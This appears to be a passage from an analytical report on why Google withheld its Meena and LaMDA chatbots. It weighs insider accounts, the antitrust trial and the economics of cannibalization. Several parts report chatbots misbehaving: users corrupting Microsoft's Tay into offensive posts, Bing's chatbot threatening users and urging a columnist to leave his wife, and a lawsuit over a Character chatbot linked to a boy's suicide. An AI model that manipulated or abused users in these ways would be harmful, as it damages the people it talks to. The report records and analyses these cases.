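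Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, has given the plainest statement from anyone at the top of the company that fear of embarrassment kept its chatbots private. At Stanford University in December 2025, he said that Google had "messed up" and had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things" (Stanford eCorner, *Google Origins and AI Futures*, 2025). He did not mention danger to users or the world.

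Brin gave a second explanation that fits none of the six motives. He said Google had not taken the technology seriously enough after publishing the Transformer paper in 2017 and had invested too little in the computing power needed to enlarge its models. If executives thought LaMDA was a curiosity, even a modest risk of bad headlines would have outweighed the small gain they expected from a launch. Such low expectations would also count against cannibalization as a motive. But Google's view may have changed between 2017 and 2021, and Brin did not say when the company began to take the models seriously.

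Some of what Brin said may be second-hand. His interviewer described him as "back at Google" to work on AI, which implies he had been away, and Brin did not claim to have taken part in the decisions about Meena or LaMDA.

### Mustafa Suleyman and the threat to search

Mustafa Suleyman is the only named former insider here who directly says that LaMDA threatened search. He co-founded DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, and later worked on LaMDA at Google. According to Greylock, the investment firm he joined next, he was Google's vice president of AI products and AI policy from 2019 to January 2022. He then started Inflection AI with the investor Reid Hoffman and launched a chatbot called Pi.

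Hoffman interviewed Suleyman in 2023 for Masters of Scale's *Empathy in AI*. Suleyman said that his team "tried really hard" to launch LaMDA but that Google was unwilling to take the risk. He said many people at the company could see that the chatbot might displace search, and that a company finds it very hard to compete with itself. He did not describe anyone refusing a launch to protect advertising. Hoffman went further and imagined Google's managers saying that they did not want to launch anything that threatened search. Hoffman was not a Google employee and had previously sat on OpenAI's board.

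Suleyman returned to the subject in 2025, after Microsoft had hired him to run its consumer AI business. According to ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT*, he said that about half the people at Google were "brutal skeptics" who thought LaMDA would never be safe, would always make things up and would undermine the search business. The other half thought it was the future of search and badly wanted to release it.

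In Suleyman's later account, from 2025, the people who thought a chatbot could replace search wanted to launch it. The sceptics expected it to be unreliable, but they also worried about search. They may have feared that false answers would damage trust in Google, or that users would prefer a convenient chatbot even if it was often wrong. Only the second fear is about cannibalization, and Suleyman did not say which one the sceptics had, so his remarks support the advertising theory less than they first seem to.

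His memory of details is also uncertain. He told Hoffman that when he joined the project in 2020, the model was much smaller than GPT-2 and almost incoherent. But the Meena model that Google described in January 2020 had 2.6 billion parameters, more than GPT-2, and scored far better on tests than an incoherent model would. He may have been remembering an earlier version. ITPro wrongly reported that he was still at Google when ChatGPT launched. He had left ten months earlier, so he could not have seen firsthand how Google decided on the release that Lemoine described.

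As a competitor, Suleyman has a reason to portray Google as timid and protective of its income. He also has a reason to stress how good LaMDA was, since he helped build it. But in 2025 he put safety and false answers first, when he could have blamed search alone. Those reasons reflect better on his former employer, which makes his account somewhat more credible.

The *Journal* reported a different worry about search. According to one person familiar with the discussions, Google's executives said that AI answers must not upset website owners, who depend on Google for visitors. This is a commercial concern about relations with publishers, and Google could lessen it by including links. Google had also been testing search products with AI-written answers internally since early 2022, according to Elizabeth Reid, its vice president of search. Executives therefore had not simply put the technology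 aside to protect the old product.

### Geoffrey Hinton's defence of Google

Geoffrey Hinton has given the most favourable account of Google's motives. A pioneer of the neural networks behind these models, he joined Google in 2013 and was a vice president and engineering fellow there, as Brown noted. When he announced his departure in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, careful not to release something that might cause harm. He thought competition from Microsoft had since pushed it into a race. Fortune (2023) reported that he also expected Google to be much more careful than Microsoft in presenting AI products.

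Hinton knew that his praise of Google might look like loyalty. *Heed the warning signs*, in The Christian Science Monitor, quoted his remark that good things he said about the company would be "much more credible" once he had left. It also reported that he had wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about the effect on Google's business. Leaving removed his most obvious reason to flatter the company, but his ten years there may still have influenced his judgement. Portraying Google as responsible also strengthens his warning, because it makes the race that followed look worse.

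He spoke as a senior scientist who led a research team in Toronto, and he did not say he had attended the meetings where managers turned down De Freitas and Shazeer. His view is therefore good evidence of how Google's caution looked to a well-informed colleague, but weaker evidence of why particular executives refused. In December 2025 he repeated the factual claim that Google "had big chatbots before other people", and Business Today (2025) reported his view that the company had held back.

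### The witnesses compared

| Witness | Role and dates at Google | When they spoke | Motive named for withholding | Stake in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaurav Nemade | Product manager on the chatbot until 2020 | March 2023 | Ordinary harms, as managers' stated ground | None obvious |
| Noam Shazeer | Engineer on LaMDA; left in late 2021 | January 2023 | None | Co-founder of a rival chatbot company |
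| Blake Lemoine | Engineer; fired in July 2022 | March 2023 | Controversy over his own claims | In dispute with Google over his dismissal |
| Jeff Dean | Head of AI in 2022 | December 2022 | Reputational risk, linked to false answers | Reassuring staff who feared Google was behind |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive throughout | December 2022 and October 2025 | Unfinished product; reputational risk | Answerable for the decision |
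| Sergey Brin | Co-founder and board member | December 2025 | Reputational risk; also too little investment | Co-founder, working on Google's current AI |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Vice president, 2019 to January 2022 | 2023 and 2025 | Threat to search; in 2025 also false answers and safety | Head of a rival company, then of AI at Microsoft |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Vice president and engineering fellow, 2013 to 2023 | May 2023 and December 2025 | Avoiding harm, of no stated kind | Long career at Google; campaigns on AI risk |

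The motives in the table follow the witnesses' positions fairly closely. Dean, Pichai and Brin, who still work for Google, mention reputation or product quality, while the witness who went to Microsoft mentions search. Each may have chosen a convenient answer. They could also all be honest, because a chief executive hears about public risk from many departments, while a manager trying to launch a chatbot hears from the people whose product it might replace. The three at Google also shouldn't count as independent witnesses to reputational risk, since colleagues tend to settle on a common explanation.

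Hindsight affects all eight accounts. Interviewers after 2022 asked why Google had missed its chance, which invites answers about timidity or complacency. In 2020, Google had to decide whether a flawed chatbot was worth the trouble, when nobody knew how popular one could be. Brin's remarks at Stanford show how much the outcome matters. He also called Google Glass, the company's computerised spectacles, a mistake because he had tried to sell it before it was ready. If Google had released Meena and faced a scandal, he might well have said the same about the chatbot.

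Shazeer and De Freitas were frustrated, and Google had fired Lemoine, so all three had reason to think badly of the managers who overruled them. Their explanations for the refusals are therefore not always reliable. But the sequence of requests and refusals is fairly well established, because Google's spokesman confirmed that reviews had kept the chatbot from wider release, and Shazeer and De Freitas did resign.

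Embarrassing admissions usually deserve extra weight, but how much depends on what else the speaker might have had to admit. Brin's "too scared" is less damaging than it sounds, because Google had competitive models by December 2025, when he said it. His admission that the company invested too little is more damaging, because it concerns its leaders' judgement. For a Google executive, the most awkward admission would be that the company held back a better product to protect its search advertising. None of the three has said this, but, as with Google's papers, little can be inferred from the omission. Sworn testimony by Google's executives in the antitrust case over search is a better place to look for such an admission.

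None of the eight says that Google withheld a chatbot out of fear of a catastrophe. Hinton's phrase about harm could include one, but he did not say so. The absence of this explanation from their accounts is more informative than its absence from Google's papers, because two of the eight had reason to notice such a fear. Suleyman and his co-founders had put the safe development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, into DeepMind's business plan in 2010. Hinton told Zhao (2025) that he timed his departure so that he could warn the public about superintelligent AI taking control. Pichai and Brin also had a reason to mention fear of a disaster, since it would be a more flattering explanation than fear of looking foolish.

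This silence is limited evidence, because these witnesses were mostly discussing one product, and none of them spoke for DeepMind's researchers, some of whom may have thought differently. Hinton's own fears had also grown recently. In March 2023 he said that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might take 20 or less. If a scientist so concerned about AI takeover had only recently come to think it might be close, the managers who turned down Meena in 2020 are unlikely to have done so to prevent a takeover.

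## Past incidents and legal liability

Dean, Pichai and Brin all gave reputation as a reason for Google's caution. One way to judge the size of that risk is to look at companies whose chatbots misbehaved in public. The best-known case before 2023 was Microsoft's Tay.

### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The chatbot wrote like a teenage girl, was meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, and learned from the people who talked to it. Microsoft explained in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that some 40 million people were already using XiaoIce, its chatbot in China, and that it wanted to see whether a similar one would appeal to a very different culture. The company had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay before the launch. It chose Twitter because it expected Tay to improve by talking to many people.

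Some users set out to corrupt Tay. Many of its worst messages came from users telling it to repeat something, but it produced others without that prompt. Ingram (2016) reported in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* that Tay denied the Holocaust and used offensive terms for a prominent female game developer. Microsoft began deleting the messages and took Tay offline about 16 hours after the launch. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 times.

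Microsoft was not very apologetic at first. *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) quoted a spokesperson who called Tay "as much a social and cultural experiment, as it is technical". *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that the head of research, Peter Lee, apologized a day later. Lee blamed a "coordinated attack" by a group of users, but also admitted "a critical oversight" and took full responsibility for it. On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. The chatbot posted about smoking drugs, then got stuck repeating one sentence several times a second, and Microsoft removed it permanently.

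Tay was a free experiment, so Microsoft lost no income when it shut the chatbot down. The company kept XiaoIce running and released a successor to Tay, called Zo, that December. Lee concluded that developers have to "iterate with many people and often in public forums". Google did nearly the opposite with Meena. Microsoft evidently found the embarrassment bearable, but Google could still have had more to fear, since its income depended on trust in its answers and Microsoft's came mostly from software.

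### Whether Tay influenced Google

The most direct evidence is a single sentence in the *Journal*'s investigation. Fox Business reported that some Google employees worried about the risks of programs like Meena after Tay's failure. The report did not name the employees or connect them to the decisions about Meena, and it attributed the executives' wariness to Google's own controversies. Gizmodo cited Tay as a warning in its report on the December 2022 staff meeting, but the reporter, not Google, made the comparison.

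In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) used the name "Instigator (Tay) effect" for cases in which a chatbot produces offensive language. They tested several chatbots on 180 examples of hostile conversation and ran automatic checks on the replies. About 19% of one small chatbot's replies failed at least one check, but none failed all of them. Some chatbots seemed to behave better when people tried to provoke them, and the researchers suspected that subtler insults had confused either the chatbots or the checks. A developer in 2021 therefore could not reliably confirm that its chatbot would not embarrass it as Tay had embarrassed Microsoft.

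Google's LaMDA team cited this work. In their 2022 paper, the researchers described asking expert analysts to provoke LaMDA into breaking its safety rules. Most participants found common faults but missed rare ones, and the researchers warned that a rare fault could have severe consequences. Tay had failed in much the same way, since Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked the kind that made Tay fail. But LaMDA did not retrain itself on each day's conversations, so a group of hostile users could not have corrupted it for everyone else. They could only have coaxed it into saying something offensive and published the result.

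This evidence shows that people at Google took the risk of a Tay-like failure seriously. But the researchers would have tested LaMDA for offensive replies whether they were worried about users or about bad press, and they would have needed those tests whether Google released the model or withheld it.

Alphabet's warnings to investors are better evidence about the company's leaders, because executives and lawyers approve them. In its annual report for that year, Alphabet (2018) warned for the first time that products using AI could raise "ethical, technological, legal, and other challenges" that might hurt its brands and reduce its revenue. Alphabet therefore recognized reputational damage and legal exposure as business risks of AI before it announced Meena. However, the warning did not mention chatbots, and companies list many dangers in these reports partly to protect themselves from shareholder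 lawsuits.

In the same paragraph of its report, Alphabet also warned that profits could suffer if its innovations were badly timed or if rivals offered something better. Investors had therefore been told about the risks of both waiting and launching. The warnings do not show how executives weighed these risks when they considered a particular chatbot.

Microsoft had added a similar warning in August 2018, more than two years after Tay. The warning listed legal liability and "brand or reputational harm" among the possible results of flawed AI. Quartz linked the change to research from that February, which found that Microsoft's facial recognition worked less well on women and people of color. If Tay had been the main reason, the company would probably have added the warning sooner.

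### Bard and Bing in February 2023

Google's first public embarrassment over a chatbot was a mistake in an advertisement for Bard, which the public could not yet use. In the advertisement, which Google posted on Twitter on 6 February 2023, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but a telescope in Chile had taken one in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8% that day, which reduced its market value by about $100 billion.

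The error can explain only part of this figure, although people often cite it as the price of one wrong answer. Investors had other reasons to sell. Microsoft had demonstrated its new Bing, a search engine with a built-in chatbot, the day before the fall. Google held its own event in Paris on the day of the fall, but gave investors little reason to think that it had caught up. Fox Business reported that both companies' previews contained factual errors, yet Microsoft's shares did not suffer a similar fall. Investors seem to have punished Google for the mistake mainly because they took it as a sign that the company was losing a race that threatened its search business.

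If so, the fall is poor evidence of what a mistake would have cost Google in 2020, when it had no such rival. The fall was also temporary, and by May Alphabet's shares were trading above their price on the day before it.

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of testers, and some soon published disturbing conversations. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, described one in which the chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Other testers reported insults and threats. Microsoft called the product a work in progress and found that long conversations were the most likely to go wrong. On 17 February it limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day.

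Blake Lemoine also criticized Bing's chatbot, saying it seemed "more unstable as a persona" than LaMDA (Fortune, 2023). If he was right, Google might have had less to fear from releasing LaMDA than Microsoft did from releasing Bing's chatbot. But Lemoine had not used Bing's chatbot and was relying on conversations others had posted, which would naturally include the strangest ones.

Microsoft began loosening the limits within days and continued over the following months. In March it announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users, and in May it dropped the waiting list. The episode led to two weeks of alarming headlines but no visible loss of customers. Bing had a small share of the search market, though, so Microsoft had fewer users to lose than Google.

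Meta made different choices when its models produced objectionable text. In August 2022, it opened a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to Americans and kept it online after reporters published its offensive remarks. That November, it withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, within three days of releasing it. Because a company can limit the damage by withdrawing a product, a small trial is less dangerous to its reputation than Google's complete refusals suggest.

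The cases from 2023 may understate the risk Google faced earlier. By 2023, millions of people had used ChatGPT and expected chatbots to make mistakes. In 2020, a false or hateful reply from Meena might have seemed a scandal unique to Google. Executives also had to decide without knowing how easily Bing would recover. Their main precedent was Tay, which failed within a day and made headlines around the world.

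### Why generated text is legally riskier than search results

Google built its search business under a US law that protects websites from liability for other people's words. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider." If a newspaper falsely calls a man a thief and Google shows that sentence in its search results, the man can sue the newspaper but generally cannot sue Google.

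Google is in a different position when its chatbot writes the sentence itself. Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A company that trains a model and runs it on its own machines seems to fit that definition when the model invents an accusation. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard a case about YouTube's recommendations. The Court later decided the case without ruling on Section 230, which left the question open.

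Companies can argue against liability that a chatbot's words depend on the user's question and on text other people wrote, and that a reply closely summarizing a web page resembles the short extracts in search results. This argument is strongest when the chatbot repeats an accusation from a source and weakest when it makes one up. Google's LaMDA was known to make up claims, so the law offered Google the least protection for the kind of error its model was most likely to make.

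A defendant who loses the protection can still win the lawsuit. In the US, a person suing for defamation must usually show that the statement was false, that someone else received it as fact, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement caused harm. Each is hard to prove when a chatbot carries a warning about errors and shows a false answer to a single user.

### How the lawsuits have turned out

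| Case | Complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Defamation: ChatGPT produced a false claim that a radio host had embezzled money | Judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 |
| *Battle v. Microsoft* | Defamation: Bing confused a businessman with a convicted man of a similar name | Judge sent the dispute to arbitration in October 2024 |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | Defamation: Meta's chatbot falsely linked an activist to the 2021 Capitol riot | Settlement in August 2025 |
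| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Copyright: Meta trained its models on authors' books | Judge ruled for Meta on training in June 2025 |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Copyright: Anthropic downloaded pirated books | $1.5 billion settlement, with preliminary approval in September 2025 |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Injury: a chatbot contributed to a boy's death; Google was also a defendant | Agreement to settle in January 2026 |

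The defamation cases have cost the companies little. Mark Walters sued OpenAI after a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and it invented an accusation against Walters. The journalist checked the claim and did not publish it. The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, that Walters had not shown fault by OpenAI, and that he had suffered no loss. A person who lost a job or customers over a false answer would have a stronger case.

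Copyright has been far more expensive. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books under fair use, an exception to copyright, but that it had no right to build a library out of pirated copies. US law lets courts award between $750 and $150,000 per work and reserves the highest sums for deliberate infringement. For about 500,000 books, that meant a possible total between $375 million and $75 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book. This was a record for a copyright case, but it was less than 1% of the company's value, which investors had just put at $183 billion.

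The Anthropic case is weaker evidence for the legal explanation of withholding than the sum suggests. Anthropic's liability came from how it obtained the books, and downloading them would have been illegal even if it had never released a model. Withholding a model only makes authors less likely to find out about the copying and prevents the model from reproducing their work for the public.

The injury suits bear most directly on Google because they involve the researchers who left when it would not release LaMDA. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Shazeer and De Freitas, and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of intense conversations with Character's chatbots. Google had not released the product, but two months before the suit it had paid to license Character's technology and rehired the founders. In May 2025 the judge let most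 of the claims proceed, including claims against Google. She allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product with a faulty design, and declined at that stage to rule that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and several other families' suits on undisclosed terms.

Google's LaMDA paper had identified part of this danger. It noted that the researchers' safety measure could not detect slow effects such as a user becoming dependent on the chatbot, and it warned that people tend to treat humanlike systems as human even when they know better. These warnings support the view that concern about ordinary harms was well founded in 2022. Garcia's lawyers used Google's earlier caution to argue that the company had known the technology was dangerous. A company that withholds a model for safety leaves a record that others can use against it if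 it later profits from something similar.

### Whether legal exposure influenced decisions before 2023

These cases show that the legal exposure was real, but they all began after ChatGPT's launch, so they cannot show that Google's managers had it in mind in 2020. There is little evidence from the time. The investor warnings of 2018 mentioned legal trouble from AI only in general terms. The LaMDA paper said someone could use the technology to damage another person's reputation, but it treated this as misuse and did not discuss defamation by Google. Even the MusicLM paper, which measured how much the model copied, did not mention lawsuits. Google's internal list of legal risks dates from January 2023, after its priorities had changed.

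Authors sued Google in 2005 for scanning millions of library books, and it took Google ten years to win a federal appeals court ruling that the scanning was fair use. Its lawyers therefore knew that copying text for a new technology could be lawful and still lead to a decade of litigation. The first prominent lawsuit over a generative model came only in November 2022, when programmers sued Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and OpenAI over Copilot, a tool that writes computer code. By then, Google had been refusing to release its chatbot for more than two years.

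The lack of documents is weaker evidence against a legal motive than it would be against most other motives. US law generally keeps a company's conversations with its lawyers confidential, and a written warning that a chatbot would defame people would be very damaging in a later trial. Companies therefore have good reason not to publish such advice. Google's spokesman cited only "various reasons" for the refusals and did not mention the law.

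OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020 despite facing the same uncertainty over Section 230 and copyright, which suggests that legal exposure alone was not a decisive obstacle. Google had much more money for a plaintiff to pursue and far more users who might come to harm, so its lawyers could reasonably have been more cautious. But Google released Bard in March 2023 even though ChatGPT's success had not changed the law on defamation or copyright. Legal risk may have added to the case for waiting, but by then Google's executives had decided that falling behind OpenAI and Microsoft was worse.

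## Search advertising: economic theory and the antitrust trial

A successful chatbot could take business from Google's own search engine, which gave Google a reason to hesitate that OpenAI did not have. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) in the government's antitrust case against Google, search and some smaller services brought in more than $162 billion in 2022, and their gross margin was at least 76% in every year from 2014 to 2021.

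None of the insiders quoted so far described a manager refusing a launch to protect search advertising income, so the case for cannibalization depends on other evidence. Economic theory can show when a dominant firm would gain by holding back a product that competes with its own. Google's executives also testified about their chatbots in 2023, at a trial where the government accused the company of holding back such a product.

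### The replacement effect

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow compared what a monopolist and a newcomer would gain from the same invention. A newcomer has no existing profits to lose, so it gains everything the invention earns, while a monopolist gains only what the new product earns beyond what the old one was already earning. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the monopolist partly replaces its own profits.

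Suppose a search engine earns its only supplier $100 million a year, and a chatbot would replace it completely and earn $130 million a year before development costs of $50 million a year. (These figures are invented.) A newcomer that expected to win the whole market would build the chatbot and come out $80 million ahead. The monopolist would gain only $30 million in extra earnings, which is less than the development cost, so it would keep the search engine. In symbols, where π stands for yearly profit before development costs:

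newcomer's gain = π(new)

monopolist's gain = π(new) − π(old)

The two gains differ by π(old), the profit from the existing business. The more profitable that business is, the less reason the monopolist has to replace it.

The replacement effect explains low investment better than it explains Google's refusal to release a working model. By 2021 Google had already paid for much of LaMDA's development. In the example, a monopolist that had already spent the $50 million would release the chatbot, because it would still earn an extra $30 million. The effect leads a company to withhold a finished product only if the product would earn less than the profit it displaces. That was plausible for a chatbot without advertisements. If the chatbot earned $60 million a year and displaced $100 million of existing profit, releasing it would cost the company $40 million a year.

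One of Google's experiments suggests that it had little to gain from improving search. For about three months in 2020, it tested the effect of making its results worse. The decline in quality was about twice what removing all of Wikipedia would cause, yet search revenue fell by less than 1%. Judge Amit Mehta, who wrote the court's opinion, concluded that Google could make search significantly worse without losing much revenue. Much better results would probably not have earned it much more, since it already handled nearly 90% of American searches. But three months may be too short for people to change their habits. Pandu Nayak, a Google executive responsible for search quality, also testified that a larger decline might drive away many more users.

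### Why a monopolist may move first

Arrow's result assumes that nobody else will launch the product if the monopolist does not. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped this assumption in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). In their model, a newcomer will obtain the invention unless the monopolist gets it first. The monopolist therefore cannot count on keeping its present profit, and has to compare controlling the new product with facing a competitor that controls it.

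Suppose that a newcomer launches the chatbot from the earlier example, and that competition reduces the two firms' combined profit to $100 million, of which the newcomer earns $60 million and the old monopolist $40 million. The newcomer therefore gains $60 million by getting the invention. The monopolist gains $130 million − $40 million = $90 million by getting it first, so it would outbid the newcomer. The same holds whenever one firm controlling the market would earn more than two competing firms earn together:

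if π(monopoly) > π(old firm) + π(newcomer), then π(monopoly) − π(old firm) > π(newcomer)

The two results are compatible because a monopolist has little reason to replace its own product unless it expects a rival, in which case it has a strong reason to act first. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the monopolist may still invest less than a newcomer if nobody knows when an invention will succeed and the invention would displace the old product entirely. Each year of delay gives the monopolist another year of its existing profits.

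Mitsuru Igami measured these effects in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), a study of companies that made hard disk drives between 1981 and 1998. Established manufacturers had lower costs than newcomers and strong reasons to move first, yet they were slower to adopt the next generation of drives. Igami estimated that cannibalization explained at least 57% of the gap. The effect can therefore be large in practice, though these manufacturers competed with one another and none had a position like Google's in search.

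In Gilbert and Newbery's model, a monopolist may patent an invention and leave it unused to keep it from others. Google instead published the Transformer design, the technology behind chatbots, in 2017, and OpenAI built its models on it. When asked why, Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge of search and search advertising, said in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) that Google had a tradition of publishing breakthrough science. Google would have been unlikely to give its rivals the design if it had already seen language models as a threat to search. If fear of cannibalization influenced Google, it probably did so later.

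### The release decision as an inequality

A company that cares only about its own profit will release a chatbot if

*C* − *D* − *L* > 0

where *C* is the profit the chatbot itself would earn, *D* is the search profit it would displace, and *L* is the expected loss from damage to the company's reputation and from legal trouble. *D* depends on what would happen without the release. If users would stay with the search engine, the company loses everything that its own chatbot takes from search. If they are already leaving for a rival's chatbot, much of that profit will go anyway.

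In a hypothetical example, a company expects its chatbot to earn $1 billion a year but displace $3 billion in search profit. It estimates the reputational and legal risks at another $2 billion a year. Releasing the chatbot would therefore have an expected net loss of $4 billion a year (1 − 3 − 2 = −4), so the company withholds it.

Then a rival launches a similar product that succeeds. The company now expects its own chatbot to earn 2, because people evidently want one. Search will lose 5 to the rival if the company stays out but only 4 if it releases a chatbot, because some users who would have left will stay. *D* is therefore 4 − 5 = −1, so a release now protects search. The public has also become used to chatbots' mistakes, so *L* falls to 1. The result is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the company releases the same model with the same faults.

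| Situation | *C* | *D* | *L* | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rival's launch | 1 | 3 | 2 | −4 | Withhold |
| After the rival's launch | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | Release |
| Before, if chatbots did not affect search | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | Withhold |
| After, if chatbots did not affect search | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Release |
| Before, with no reputational or legal risk | 1 | 3 | 0 | −2 | Withhold |
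| After, with no reputational or legal risk | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 | Release |

The decision changes in the same way if the chatbot has no effect on search, or if it carries no reputational or legal risk. Google's change of course after ChatGPT therefore cannot show whether it had held back to protect search, to avoid those risks, or both.

The inequality includes harm to users only to the extent that it also harms the company. A company that cared about its users for their own sake would also subtract the expected harm to them. If it valued that harm at 3, it would withhold the chatbot both before the rival's launch (−7) and after it (−1). If it valued the harm at only 1, it would withhold the chatbot before the launch (−5) but release it after (1). A company that releases a flawed model to answer a rival may therefore have cared about its users, but not enough to accept the commercial loss from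 withholding it.

### What a chatbot answer cost

The profit *C* depends on running costs, which outsiders could only estimate in early 2023. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters that February that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search, though he expected the expense to fall quickly. Morgan Stanley put the cost of an ordinary Google search at about a fifth of a cent. It estimated that answering half of Google's queries with 50-word replies from a model like ChatGPT could add $6 billion to Google's yearly costs by 2024, or about 8% of Alphabet's operating profit in 2022.

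Dylan Patel and Afzal Ahmad of the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *The Inference Cost of Search Disruption* (2023) that a ChatGPT query cost OpenAI 0.36 cents, while an average Google search brought in 1.61 cents and cost 1.06 cents. At those rates, adding a ChatGPT answer to every search would have cut Google's search profit by about two-thirds, or $36 billion a year. SemiAnalysis told Reuters that Google's own chips and other savings could reduce the added cost to about $3 billion.

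The estimates differ so widely partly because they rest on different search volumes. Morgan Stanley assumed Google handles 3.3 trillion searches a year, while the SemiAnalysis figures imply about 10 trillion. The 1.06-cent estimate also included nearly the full cost of running the search business, while the fifth-of-a-cent estimate included far less.

Google's revenue is also spread unevenly across searches, which averages do not show. Raghavan testified that about 80% of searches show no advertisements and fewer than 2% show four, the maximum. A written answer to a search without advertisements would have added to Google's costs without bringing in revenue, but it would not have displaced advertising. The risk of displacing advertising came mainly from the other 20% of searches, such as those for a hotel or a vacuum cleaner.

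So although running costs were a good reason not to add a chatbot to every search, they were a poor reason to refuse a small public demonstration. At two cents an answer, a million answers a day would have cost about $7 million a year, which Google could easily have afforded.

### The Justice Department's theory

The US Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google in October 2020 over its contracts paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default. Google paid more than $26 billion under these contracts in 2021. The case did not originally concern chatbots, but AI had become part of the argument by the time the trial began in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's launch.

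Alba and Nylen (2023), in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*, reported the strongest form of the department's theory, which was that Google was far ahead in generative AI (models that produce text or images) and held it back for fear of losing its monopoly in search. The department's main evidence was how quickly Google, following an internal "code red", released its own tools after Microsoft entered the market. Proof that Google had deliberately delayed a technology would have helped show that its monopoly harmed consumers. Similar arguments had worked in the case that broke up the telephone company AT&T in the 1980s.

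After the trial, the US Department of Justice made a more modest claim. Its *Plaintiffs’ Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024), which set out the facts its lawyers wanted the judge to accept, argued that the contracts protected Google from competition and so weakened its reasons to invest in search. The department's expert, the economist Michael Whinston, testified that "Google is going to run faster if it has more competition". The lawyers gave Bard as a recent example, because Google had announced it one day before Microsoft presented its new Bing, and wrote that competition had forced Google to change its plans. In that part of the filing, they did not claim that Google had kept LaMDA from the public to protect its advertising.

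The department's own case made the stronger claim harder to defend. Elsewhere in the same filing, it argued that generative AI systems were not a reasonable substitute for search engines. It needed this argument because Google would look less like a monopolist if chatbots counted as competitors. But if chatbots could not replace search, Google had less reason to fear them. The two positions do not strictly conflict, since a poor substitute today could become a serious threat in five years.

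The lawyers had better evidence that advertising influenced Google's decisions about search in general. In 2018 Raghavan wrote in an email that engineers wanted to quit because they thought the company paid "lip service to the user experience" while squeezing out revenue. In 2019 Ben Gomes, then head of search, worried that search was "getting too close to the money". The same year, a team proposed copying the privacy features of DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine. Raghavan wanted data on how this would affect users and Google's ability to build a good search and advertising system.

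These emails date from the two years before Google announced Meena and were not meant for the public. They make it more plausible that managers would have asked how a chatbot might affect advertising. But none of them mentions chatbots, and the lawyers chose them from millions of pages because they were damaging.

Google replied in its *Defendant's Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024), which is also advocacy, that responding to competition once or twice does not prove that a company faced none the rest of the time. It also cited its own expert, Kevin Murphy, who testified that economic theory does not settle whether tougher competition makes a firm invest more or less. Murphy was right about the theory, because Arrow's model and Gilbert and Newbery's give opposite answers. Only facts about Google could show which model applied.

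### What Google's executives said under oath

Raghavan gave the most direct explanation on 26 October 2023, when Google's own lawyer questioned him. He said that ChatGPT had put language models in front of users, something Google had been testing but had felt was "not quite yet responsible" because of concerns about factuality and toxicity. He explained that the models got answers wrong more often "than we would tolerate at Google" and could "go on a rant". Google had therefore kept the technology out of public view while gradually developing it.

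He oversaw both search and search advertising, so he was well placed to know, and lying under oath is a crime. His two reasons also match the faults that Google's researchers had measured in LaMDA. But he had a strong reason not to say that Google was protecting its advertising, because that would have greatly strengthened the government's case. His phrase about what Google would tolerate, like Jeff Dean's answer to staff, also leaves open whether the company was protecting its users or its reputation for accuracy.

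Mehta then asked whether the written summaries Google was then testing in search appeared for commercial queries. Raghavan said they did, for example when someone wanted to buy a stroller, but that Google held them back on many other subjects, including law and medicine, where it did not yet trust their quality. One would expect a company worried mainly about its advertising to do the reverse, because commercial searches carry the advertisements. This is good evidence about 2023 but weaker evidence about earlier years, because by 2023 Microsoft had entered the market and Google still showed its usual results below the summaries.

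Nayak's testimony countered the broader charge that Google had left its AI unused. He said that for years the company kept machine learning out of its search rankings because it wanted people to understand how the rankings worked. It began using machine learning in ranking in 2015 and then added a series of language models. He also said that it would be risky for any company to leave ranking entirely to such models. Google was thus wary of AI in search well before chatbots existed because its engineers could not fully explain what the models did, a reason unrelated to advertising.

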